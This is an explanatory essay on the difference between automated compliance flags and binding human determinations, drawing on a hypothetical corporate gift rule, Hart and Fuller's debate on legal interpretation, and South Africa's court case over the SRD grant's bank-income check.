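# Automated compliance indicators and binding determinations in policy enforcement

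## Written policies, automated checks and the people who decide

Organisations write rules for their staff, customers, suppliers and computer systems, and many now use software to check whether those rules are followed. A written policy is a rule, such as a law, a regulation, a company rule or a platform's terms of service, that a body entitled to make it has put in writing. An automated compliance indicator is a signal that a machine produces about whether a case complies with such a policy. A determination is a decision by someone with authority that settles whether a breach took place and what follows from it. The indicator is evidence for the determination, which has consequences for somebody even when that evidence is poor.

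### The gift rule and the €80 dinner

A hypothetical company's code of conduct includes the rule "employees may not accept gifts worth more than €50 from suppliers". Software compares the company's hospitality records with that limit and flags an employee whose records show an €80 dinner that a supplier paid for. A compliance officer investigates, finds that the employee broke the rule and issues a written warning.

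Four separate things are present here:

- the text of the rule, which the company wrote and which applied to the employee before any software ran
- the flag, which the software produced by comparing one number with another
- the finding that the employee broke the rule, which the compliance officer made
- the sanction, in this case a written warning, which the officer chose from several possible responses.

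A breach, an automated flag, an officer's finding and a sanction don't always occur together. A dinner that nobody recorded breaks the rule but raises no flag. A flag may be wrong because someone typed €80 instead of €30. The officer may find a breach but impose no sanction, perhaps because the employee reported the dinner the next morning. Employees have most to fear when a flag triggers a warning without anyone having made a finding.

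A flag is an indicator output that a case may breach the policy, and a pass is an output that reports no breach. A pass is not a finding of compliance, because it covers only what the software tested. *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*, a US federal regulation published online in the eCFR, allows federal employees to accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per source per occasion, and up to $50 a year from any one source. In one of its examples, six people from six defence contractors each contribute $20 to a $120 desk clock. Software that compared each contribution with the $20 limit would return six passes, but the regulation treats the clock as a single $120 gift, which the employee may not accept.

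Interpretation means working out what the words of a policy require in a particular case. For the dinner, someone has to decide whether a meal is a gift and, if the €80 covered two guests, whether the gift is worth €80 or €40. The people who configured the software have already decided both, perhaps without noticing, by counting meals as gifts and using the total on the bill. Other questions involve no figure to compare. The US regulation allows gifts clearly motivated by a family relationship or personal friendship, and the relevant factors include the history of the relationship and who actually paid. In one example, three law partners on friendly terms with a Federal Trade Commission employee invite the employee to a golf tournament. The employee must decline, partly because the law firm is paying the fees.

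The determination consists of the compliance officer's finding and choice of sanction. Written policies often name the office that may make a determination. A US federal employee who wins a cash award for public service may accept it only if an agency ethics official has determined in writing that the award belongs to an established programme of recognition. The regulation's example is an employee of the National Institutes of Health who has won the Nobel Prize. An accountable decision-maker is a named person or office that has the power to decide and must give reasons and answer for them. In the invented company, that is the compliance officer.

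A binding determination, correct or not, applies to the parties until someone changes it through a recognised procedure. If the officer misread the bill, the warning stays in the employee's file until an appeal removes it. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes baseball's traditional position, in which nobody may dispute or change the plate umpire's call of a ball or a strike. A website that scores umpires put their individual accuracy in 2025 at between 91% and 96%, and the mistaken calls counted like the others. A mistaken flag, however, is only bad evidence, and the company can discard it as soon as someone spots the error.

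### What an indicator is easily mistaken for

An automated check can differ from the written rule, though people often treat them as the same. The software in the example tests whether a recorded amount exceeds 50 and whether the payer is a supplier. It does not use the rule's terms "gift", "accept" and "worth". The check and the rule can differ even when the rule seems to be a matter of measurement. Wang and colleagues followed Major League Baseball's seven years of experiments with a camera system that judges whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. The rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional box over home plate, from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, with the batter in position to swing. The system uses a flat plane above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. The league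 settled on height because it could not measure stance reliably enough. It gave up the box partly because umpires rarely call a strike on a curveball that only clips the box, although the rulebook makes that pitch a strike.

Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology of this kind is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. That is a fair description of baseball, because the league writes the rules, chose the system's settings and made its output final whenever a team challenges a call. The invented company has done nothing comparable. Its employees agreed to a written sentence about gifts, and they can insist on being judged by that sentence until the company amends it.

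Product vocabulary adds to the confusion. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a service called AWS Config that checks the settings of customers' systems, and it calls each check a "rule". AWS defines the result COMPLIANT as passing "the conditions of the compliance check", which is narrower than complying with a law or standard. AWS's *Operational Best Practices for FedRAMP(Moderate)*, which maps such checks to US government security requirements for cloud services, states that AWS's packs of checks "are not designed to fully ensure compliance" and that customers must make their own assessment.

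An indicator also differs from an automatic block. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) separates rules that people can break, at the risk of punishment, from rules built into a system so that the forbidden action fails. A driver can exceed a speed limit and be fined, but nobody can log in to an account without the password, so there is no breach to punish. The invented company could install a block, such as a booking system that refuses any supplier-hosted dinner above €50. There would then be no flag, finding or sanction. However, blocks often rely on the same measurements as flags. An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting when it detects drink on the driver's breath, so a faulty sensor can strand a sober driver without any person having decided to stop them.

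The last confusion is between an indicator and a decision. Hicks argues that security tools that detect misconduct after the event collect evidence, and people with the authority to act on it decide the consequences. His example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the digital certificates that vouch for websites. Anyone can watch the logs for suspicious certificates, but in practice only browser makers such as Google and Mozilla can punish the firm that issued one, by making their browsers reject its certificates. They make that decision internally.

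The British environment ministry, Defra, makes the same distinction in a small experiment similar to the gift example. Its *Checking spending against policy* describes software that will compare expense claims, receipts and card payments with policy and report the ones that look wrong. A person reviews everything the software flags, and it cannot hold up or release a payment.

Automated flags resolve nothing if nobody reviews them. US regulators imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America in October 2026 over failures in its monitoring for suspicious transactions. According to Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, the bank had 200,000 system-generated alerts in 2024 with no investigator assigned to them. Problems also arise when a flag leads to a consequence without a person reviewing it first. Much of this automation is routine and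 legally harmless, according to the National Law Review, but the stakes can be high. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for fully automated deactivations of drivers' accounts, and the fine is now under appeal.

### Why organisations use indicators

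The most obvious reason to automate policy checks is that there is too much material for any workforce to read. Online platforms in the European Union must file a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days in 2026, or some 21 million a day. The platforms reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

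Speed matters even where the numbers are modest. At the Environment Agency, one of the bodies in the Defra group, two people spend most of their time checking expense claims before payment, and the work peaks at the start of each month. Because the team is small, Defra has cut back the same checks elsewhere. Without automated first checks, some claims may therefore realistically go unchecked, an argument for indicators that critics sometimes overlook. Private companies report similar pressure. Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026) summarises work by the law firm's policy centre, which found that compliance teams face fast-changing regulation and demands to work faster with limited resources. The centre recommends starting with low-risk, high-volume tasks and says organisations are fully accountable for the outcome whether or not they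 automate.

Two tired officers may treat the same case differently, whereas a fixed test gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. Bank of America's system automatically released payments whenever an alert matched criteria that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false alarm. Crowley and Priamursky observe that any error in such a clearance can become a permanent rule.

### Kinds of indicator in use

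**Fixed tests on data** compare recorded facts with conditions that someone has written in advance. The €50 check is one, and so is an AWS Config check that flags an unencrypted storage volume. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version for cybersecurity and privacy standards. Its tests output COMPLIANT if the evidence meets every condition, NON-COMPLIANT if it meets none and PARTIAL otherwise. One test, for the security article of the EU's data protection law, requires encryption of stored data, encryption of data in transit and coverage of at least 95%. A simulated electricity company met the first two conditions but reported coverage of 85%, so the output was PARTIAL.

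Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues call each output a "determination", but it is an indicator, because nobody with authority over the company has decided anything. When they tested the program, they also found that it accepts evidence that a company has declared but not substantiated. If the electricity company had simply entered 95%, the output would have been COMPLIANT.

**Statistical scores.** A model estimates from past cases how likely a new one is to be a breach. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to the legal magazine Counsel, DWP trained the model on past fraudulent claims, and it gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee then reviews the available information on a high-risk request and approves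 or declines it. Other requests receive automatic approval, so a low score can serve as the decision to pay. A similar model at the invented company might flag an employee for dining often with one supplier before contract renewals, even if no single gift exceeded €50.

In October 2025 the AI developer OpenAI released two language models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Older classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples and never receive the policy text. Given the gift rule and the dinner record, a language model could assess whether the meal is a gift, which the €50 check cannot do. That assessment is still an indicator, and OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all" to use such conclusions. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to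 ChatGPT*, call supplying rules as a prompt "policy-as-prompt" and caution that it cannot by itself fully govern what a model does.

Automated analysis can also check an organisation's own policies. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) tested PACE, a tool that compares an organisation's security policies with a standard list of controls. It marks each control as fully, partially or not covered and attaches the supporting passages. An organisation may not follow the practices its policies describe, so full coverage does not prove that it is secure. Saha and Shukla designed the tool to support review, and they hold the reviewer responsible for any audit finding.

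### The questions at issue

How much the flag on the €80 dinner proves depends on how the software works and how often it flags dinners that turn out to be allowed. What makes the compliance officer's finding binding, when the same words from a colleague would change nothing? When does an indicator become a determination? An officer who approves every flag without reading it has arguably handed the decision to the software and decides only in name, and the same may be true of an office that pays every claim with a low score. If the sentence in the code of conduct is to remain the authority, what must the people who oversee the software be able to see, question and overturn?

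## What interpreting a written policy involves

The compliance officer who receives the flag on the €80 dinner has a sentence in a code of conduct and an entry in a hospitality record. To reach a finding, the officer must establish what happened, find the rule that applies and decide what its words mean. They must then consider whether an exception or the rule's purpose changes the result, and how much the rule leaves to their own judgement. The officer usually does this in a minute, without thinking of it as interpretation.

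### The steps, applied to the gift rule

The record gives an amount, a restaurant and a supplier's name. It doesn't show who sat at the table, or whether the employee later paid the supplier back. These are questions of evidence that can't be settled by interpreting the rule.

The officer then needs the version of the code that was in force on the day of the dinner, and any text that ranks above it. The *Guidelines on Gifts and Hospitality* of EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, rest on a provision of the EU Staff Regulations that bars officials from accepting any favour, gift or payment from outside the institution without permission. The guidelines also define "official" to include temporary agents, contractual agents and special advisers, some of whom might not have thought the word covered them. Similarly, if the person at dinner was a contractor for the invented company, the officer has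 to determine whether the code's word "employee" covers them. Bribery law also ranks above the code, so a €45 dinner can satisfy the gift rule and still be illegal.

The officer then has to decide what the policy's words mean. Besides deciding whether a dinner is a "gift", the officer may have to decide whether a firm that hopes to win its first contract is already a "supplier". "Worth" could refer to what the supplier paid or to what the employee would have paid. Courts also interpret individual words, with more at stake, as a South African court did with "income" in the rules for a welfare grant.

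The officer also has to look for exceptions, which may be elsewhere in the code, and consider what the rule is for. Its purpose is presumably to stop suppliers from using gifts to win favourable treatment. Lawyers disagree about whether an officer may rely on that purpose when it conflicts with the plain words. Finally, the text may give the officer a choice. The officer has no choice about whether an €80 gift breaches the gift rule, but the company lets the officer choose the sanction.

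In practice the officer moves back and forth between these steps. An officer who decides that "worth" means each person's share of a bill has to go back and ask how many people ate.

### Four harder gifts

If a supplier pays for an €80 dinner for two, the amount that counts as given to the employee may depend on who the second diner was. If it was the supplier's sales manager, the employee received only €40 and did not breach the policy. If it was the employee's partner, the supplier has arguably given the employee the whole €80.

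An employee enters a prize draw by dropping a business card into a bowl at a supplier's trade-fair stand, and wins a €300 tablet. The tablet looks like a gift because the supplier gave it away and the employee paid nothing. However, the supplier did not choose the winner, and a prize that anyone at the fair could have won is a poor way to buy influence. The officer might reasonably want to know whether the draw was honest and who else entered.

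A supplier sends an employee two €30 bottles of wine. The employer's policy bans "gifts worth more than €50", which can mean any single gift above €50 or gifts that exceed €50 together. Two bottles sent on the same day look like one €60 gift, but one sent in January and another in November do not. According to the European Commission's *Staff and ethics*, EU staff need permission to accept a gift unless it is worth no more than €50 "and there is no accumulation". This wording covers the second bottle but doesn't specify how far back to count. The US regulation on federal employees does specify the period, by setting an annual cap.

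**A gift accepted out of politeness.** The owner of a supplier's factory gives a visiting employee a €120 tea set in front of the owner's family, and the employee accepts because refusing would insult them. The rule's wording plainly applies, so the only question is whether the reason for accepting counts. Real policies differ on this. SIPO's *Information notice*, guidance for Irish civil servants, tells them to refuse anything beyond routine hospitality unless accepting is clearly in their department's interest. The Planning Inspectorate's *Acceptance of gifts, benefits and hospitality*, for staff who handle planning appeals in England, recommends "a polite but firm refusal" in any case of doubt. Under the invented company's rule, the employee could perhaps accept the tea set on the company's behalf and hand it over on returning. If the officer still finds a breach, the circumstances are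 a good reason for a light sanction.

These cases are difficult for different reasons. A phrase is vague when it lacks a sharp boundary. Under the Irish guidance, civil servants are to refer "lavish meals" to a superior, but no amount of research would identify a price at which a meal becomes lavish, so somebody has to draw a line. A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more meanings, each of which may be precise. "Gifts worth more than €50" is ambiguous, and whoever drafted it may be able to explain which meaning they intended.

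Two rules conflict when each is clear but nobody can follow both. If the company's travel policy required staff to accept customary presents from hosts abroad, the employee with the tea set would breach one policy or the other, and the officer would have to know which ranks higher. Some conflicts disappear on a closer reading. The EU Staff Regulations require permission for any gift, while the Commission's summary requires none for gifts worth up to €50. The two are consistent if the summary is read as giving permission in advance for those gifts, which makes sense.

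Discretion is different because it is usually deliberate. The Irish guidance, for example, refers questions about lavish meals to the civil servant's superior. It specifies who decides and leaves the answer to that person.

### Hart, Fuller and the vehicle in the park

The best-known account of why such doubts persist comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use them to communicate. These instances form a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others.

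Deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra. A "no vehicles" rule applies to roller skates only if they are vehicles, which is the point in dispute. In Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and a sound decision will draw on some view of what the law ought to be. Hart later called this uncertainty about how general words apply to borderline cases open texture. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes, he also held that judges need some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in every future situation. Under the gift rule, a €500 watch from a supplier is in the core and the raffle prize is in the penumbra.

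Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He did not dispute that some cases are harder than others, but he objected that words alone don't settle even the easy ones. A noisy car is an easy case, he argued, because it must stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking in it. He then asked whether the rule would also exclude a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

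Fuller's other example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One defendant, a passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., was sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Only the passenger slept, yet Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the man with the pillow and release the passenger without being unfaithful to the law.

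The gift rule produces similar pairs. If an employee's mother runs a firm that supplies the company, her €100 birthday present is plainly a gift worth more than €50 from a supplier. The US regulation has a written exception for family presents, but the invented code does not. By contrast, a supplier who sends a €49 bottle every Friday may never break the rule if each gift counts separately, even though he spends over €2,500 on the employee in a year.

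Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart and Fuller both chose their examples badly. A truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, in which case the rule's words do not conflict with the sensible result. The sleeping passenger is a better example because sleep is a physical state and the passenger was asleep. Schauer also rejects Fuller's charge that Hart relied on the meaning of isolated words, since Hart's argument works equally well for whole sentences. His most damaging point is that Fuller's own example depends on words having a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. The truck memorial is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle, and nobody would worry about a memorial bed of poppies.

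According to Schauer, the remaining question is whether officials have the power, or the duty, to depart from the plain reading when it gives a bad result. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case, a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. Both the majority and the dissent accepted that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

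An organisation can answer Schauer's question by stating whether its officers may depart from the words of a policy and who must approve a departure. There are good reasons to keep that power narrow. Almeida, Knobe and colleagues (2022) observe in *Purposes in Law and in Life* that legal philosophers have long debated how to attribute a purpose to a rule. Different purposes can lead to opposite answers. A silent electric car may enter the park if the rule protects quiet, but not if it protects pedestrians. Employees can read the words of a gift rule before they accept anything, but can only guess which purpose the officer will have in mind.

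### How people apply rules when text and purpose diverge

Hart and Fuller argued from invented cases and their own intuitions about the right answer. Researchers have since put such cases to the public. In one series of experiments, in Portuguese with mostly Brazilian volunteers, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run about and barked at customers. Of these, 97% thought a customer with a misbehaving dog broke the rule, 48% thought a customer with a guide dog did, and 7% thought a customer with a goldfish did.

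In a second experiment, 200 people judged conduct under four rules, including no vehicles in the park and no sleeping at the station. The researchers separately varied whether the conduct broke the rule's text and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. The estimated probability that a participant would find a breach was 62% when the conduct broke only the text, such as wearing brand-new shoes in a house where the owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. It was 22% when the conduct defeated only the purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. The pattern was the same among participants with legal training.

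This apparent support for Hart depended on what else the researchers asked. In a later experiment, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Those who did not also rate the person's moral blame gave almost the same score to text-only breaches (3.46) as to purpose-only ones (3.54). Those who did rate blame gave scores of 4.58 and 3.45, respectively. Apparently people are more willing to find that someone broke a rule when they can record separately that the person did nothing wrong. A compliance form with separate boxes for the finding and the blame may therefore produce more findings of breach than a form with a single box.

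The preference for the text also appears outside Brazil. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants in total. In a survey experiment across 15 countries, participants generally followed the letter of a rule over its spirit, though the strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. In a two-player game that rewarded matching answers but allowed no communication, participants kept closer to the literal meaning, which gave them an obvious point to agree on. Compliance officers in different branches of a company are in a similar position if they want to treat staff alike.

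Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 115 people on rules about dogs, vehicles, shoes and hunting, using published and newly written cases. A rule's text and its purpose each influenced the answers of both the people and the language models in the study. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

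These experiments show that reasonable people disagree about cases as ordinary as a guide dog, though none of them can show which reading of a rule is right. A restaurant owner who wants guide dogs admitted would be wise to say so on the sign.

### Rules and standards

The invented company could have written its policy without the €50 limit. The Planning Inspectorate explains that Britain's Civil Service Code, for example, bars civil servants from accepting anything that "might reasonably be seen to compromise their personal judgement or integrity". Lawyers call this kind of norm a standard, and one like the €50 limit a rule.

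*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. Whoever writes a rule settles its content before anyone acts. An adjudicator settles much of a standard's content later, when applying it to something a person has already done. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to investigate and decide in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, for people working out what they may do and for whoever judges them later.

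Whether a rule or a standard is better therefore depends partly on how often the question comes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule setting a €50 limit costs the company €5,000 in staff time to agree on and €5 each time someone asks a question about it. A general standard about integrity costs €500 to write and €50 per question. At 100 questions, each has cost €5,500, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. A large company with thousands of supplier dinners a year should probably set a fixed limit, but a firm with two a year may manage with the standard.

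Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as a norm requires when they can easily find out what it requires. An employee can check a menu against €50 before ordering, but may not learn what "reasonably be seen to compromise" means until an officer applies it to the dinner. However, the clearer rule fits its purpose less well. The €50 limit covers the mother's birthday present but not the weekly bottle, while an officer applying the standard could decide both cases correctly.

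In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how detailed a policy is from when its content is decided. A rule can be crude, like a single limit for all staff, or elaborate, with different limits for each country and grade. A standard can also list factors to consider, as the US exception for gifts between friends does.

Many policies mix rules and standards, sometimes without their drafters noticing. The gift rule attaches a precise number to the word "gift", which is fairly open to interpretation. *Standard Textualism*, a review of every divided US Supreme Court decision on the meaning of a statute from the 2020 to 2022 terms, concludes that reading laws by their ordinary meaning typically produces standards, because ordinary language is standard-like. Keeping to the text therefore does not guarantee a rule that anyone can apply mechanically.

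### What guidance and precedent can settle

A company lawyer might object that the company could avoid all this doubt by publishing guidance. The guidance could state that meals are gifts, that diners divide the bill equally, that prizes count at their shop price and that gifts from one supplier add up over a calendar year. It could also require employees to hand in anything they accepted out of politeness. All four cases above would then have answers, most of which software could calculate.

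The objection is largely right about cases that someone has already thought of. Guidance also saves money, since an officer who has decided how to treat raffle prizes does not have to decide again. Past decisions have a similar effect. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Hart and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein agree that rules acquire meaning as people interpret them in successive contexts, although Sunstein gives precedents more importance than the general rule.

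Precedents still need interpreting. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, describes judges who notice that every vehicle in their past cases ran on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. If they treat those features as the test, they will ban wheelchairs from the park and let helicopters land there. The past cases are consistent with that test and with many better ones, so judges can't tell from the cases alone which features matter. Hart replied that critics who used this kind of example exaggerated how often the law is unclear. That is fair, but it doesn't help a judge decide a case where the law is unclear.

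Guidance has the same limits as the rule it explains, because the people who write it also use general words and can't foresee everything. The Irish notice resolves one doubt about hospitality but creates another about which meals are "lavish". New kinds of gift also keep appearing, as Hart expected when he wrote that human invention continually produces variants on the familiar. Suppose a supplier gives an employee a digital token worth €5 that trades at €400 a month later. The guidance covers prizes, meals and annual totals but not when to value a gift, so the officer will have to decide.

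## How automated compliance indicators are built and what they prove

A compliance officer interprets a gift rule one case at a time, but the people who build an automated check have to decide in advance how to interpret it. The software then applies their interpretation to every record it receives, even if it is wrong.

### From a clause to a status

Building the company's €50 check takes six steps, and each fixes the answer to a question that the code of conduct leaves open.

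| Step | An answer it fixes for the gift rule | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a clause | The software will check the €50 limit but not the ban on bribes | Compliance manager |
| Choose a proxy | The total on the bill stands for what the gift was worth | Compliance manager or software supplier |
| Choose the data | Only hospitality records count, so the software misses a parcel sent to an employee's home | IT department |
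| Code the test | Each bill stands alone, so two €30 dinners never add up to €60 | Programmer |
| Set a threshold | The software flags bills above €50, or above €45 to allow for unrecorded tips | Compliance manager |
| Report a status | A record with no amount shows as a pass | Programmer |

The compliance manager probably has authority to interpret the code of conduct, but the programmer doesn't. Yet by testing each bill separately, the programmer has decided that small gifts should never be added together, and that question made the two bottles of wine a hard case. The company's lawyers might have decided differently, but nobody asked them because the choice looked like a detail of the database.

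Large organisations often put more stages between a written requirement and the test for it. ServiceNow's *Structural overview of Policy and Compliance Management* describes a commercial product that a company uses to pick out individual requirements from an outside law or standard. The company then writes its own policy, sets objectives for meeting it, creates a control for each system or department, and attaches indicators that test the controls. For example, the payment-card industry's security standard requires companies to encrypt cardholder data sent over public networks. By the time an indicator tests a particular server, several people have restated that requirement in their own words.

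In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described errors in a computer system that Colorado used to decide who qualified for benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Citron argued that programmers inevitably interpret a policy when they translate it into code, often without knowing the field, and that programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones. The altered rules were in effect new policy, which American agencies normally have to publish for comment before adopting.

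Putting a policy into code also lets anyone with access read the result. A company can find a wrong line of code and correct it for everyone overnight, which is easier than discovering and changing the habits of 40 compliance officers. But to find the error, someone who understands the policy has to compare the code with the policy's text.

### South Africa's R624 bank check

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and now pays R370 a month to about 8 million working-age adults. Two campaigning organisations challenged the rules for deciding who receives it. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the Gauteng High Court's judgment, describes in unusual detail an eligibility check that departed from the text of the rules it was meant to apply.

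The written policy is a set of ministerial regulations that require applicants to have "insufficient means". The regulations define this as not receiving income or financial support, and a separate clause sets the limit at R624 a month. To test applicants' means, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) may use the applicant's declaration, a questionnaire, searches of government databases and a check with the applicant's bank.

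The minister therefore publicly chose the clause, the limit and the use of bank data. When the minister adopted the R624 limit in 2022, it matched the official food poverty line. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, that line has since risen to R855, but the limit is still R624. It is harder to say who decided what counts as income. The bank check added up all the money that entered an account during the month, whatever its purpose, and excluded anyone whose total exceeded R624.

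The High Court read the word differently, holding that "income" in these regulations means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. One-off payments and money an applicant is holding for somebody else are not income.

Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) describes a hypothetical applicant who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral. Suppose six relatives each send her R400, and she earns R250 a month washing clothes.

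| Money entering the account in one month | Bank check | High Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pay for washing clothes | R250 | R250 |
| Six contributions to the funeral | R2,400 | R0 |
| Total to compare with R624 | R2,650 | R250 |
| Result | Refused | Eligible |

An official with the undertaker's invoice could resolve this in minutes, but the rules made that very difficult. Under regulations that the South African Government issued in 2022, if the bank check contradicted the government databases, the bank result "must be used to make the final determination". The High Court found that the bank check still took precedence. On appeal, the applicant could rely only on evidence she had supplied with her application, and the online form had no place to upload an invoice. The form did have a question about how much money she had received in the past month, including gifts and assistance,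 but an honest answer would have confirmed the R2,650.

The database searches caused a different kind of error. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly, so people still appeared on the unemployment insurance or student aid lists after their payments had stopped. allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that 2.1 million of the first 3.3 million rejections in 2020 came from matches with the unemployment insurance database, and that SASSA later said up to 85% of those may have been wrong. The government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, which the court called absurd because the databases belong to the government.

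The state defended the bank check on grounds of scale, fraud and cost. The National Treasury argued that any reasonable system for paying out public money needs safeguards, that no other method could prove an individual's income as reliably, and that without the check the grant would in effect go to everyone. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the Department of Social Development also called bank verification one of its most accurate methods. The check could record deposits accurately and still be wrong about a person's income.

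The High Court agreed that safeguards were necessary and that a grant on this scale carries a huge risk of abuse. But it found the bank check unfair and unreasonable, and concluded that the state persisted with it to reduce the number of recipients. It declared both the bank and database checks invalid, and deleted the word "not" from the rule on appeals so that applicants can submit new evidence. The state had already conceded that its appeal process was too narrow.

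The state also argued that ignoring substantial loans and gifts would produce senseless results and cost up to R60 billion a year. The court dismissed the figure as speculative, but the argument about results has some force. Under the court's order, "financial support" means regular money the recipient has a legal right to receive. An applicant whose friend voluntarily sends R5,000 every month would appear to have neither income nor financial support. A better definition could include the friend's R5,000 and leave out the funeral money. The bank check still could not apply that definition, because it did not distinguish deposits by their purpose.

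The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for the department and SASSA told the judges that about 15 million people are on the system and that human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). Counsel accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. The Treasury estimated that the wider changes the claimants want would cost up to R139 billion a year, although Roberts gives the top of the range as R109 billion.

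A high volume of cases is a good reason to automate the first check, but a weaker reason to refuse to look at an invoice afterwards. Roberts reports that, according to the claimants' counsel, applicants file a million appeals a month and 99% fail. If an official spent ten minutes on each, the work would require roughly 1,000 full-time staff. That is a large office, but its cost would be small relative to the grant's 2024/25 budget of R33.6 billion.

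Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The SRD grant now runs until March 2028, and the government has postponed the replacement policy until the court rules.

### What a status can hide

Most dashboards show compliance in two colours, but the underlying results are often more varied. XCCDF, a format for security checklists published by the US standards institute NIST, allows nine results for each rule: pass, fail, error, unknown, not applicable, not checked, not selected, informational and fixed. "Not checked" means that the software did not evaluate the rule, for example because nobody had written a test for it. "Error" can mean that the tool lacked permission to read a setting, and "unknown" that it could not interpret the output. "Fixed" means that the rule failed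 and someone has since repaired the fault.

Suppose a checklist contains 100 rules, of which 57 pass, three fail and 40 are "not checked". A dashboard that leaves out the unchecked rules will show 95% compliance, and one that divides the passes by all 100 will show 57%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but a manager who sees only the 95% has no reason to ask about the 40 unchecked rules.

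A status can also be out of date. In ServiceNow's product, a control that passes its test stays marked compliant until the next scheduled test, which can be a day, a week, a month or a quarter away. If a server passes a quarterly encryption test on 1 January and an administrator switches encryption off on 2 January, the control will stay marked compliant until April. The status shows only that the control passed its last test, so a sensible dashboard would display the date of that test.

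Refusals can be equally uninformative. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) reports that 71% of grant rejections from December 2023 to February 2024 carried the label "alternative income source identified". The institute is a claimant in the South African case, but the label is SASSA's. Rejected applicants could not tell from this label whether the system had found a salary, an old database entry or money for a funeral.

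### Twelve checkers for the EU's AI Act

Some indicators cover a whole statute. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, and imposes detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Small firms without lawyers have turned to free online tools that ask about their product and report which parts of the Act apply. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. They ran six invented products through the eight tools that use questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

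The tools mostly cover the parts of the Act that are easy to turn into questions. Ten of the 12 cover the banned practices and the test for whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. A firm can say in one click whether its software ranks job applicants, but showing that its records are adequate takes more than that.

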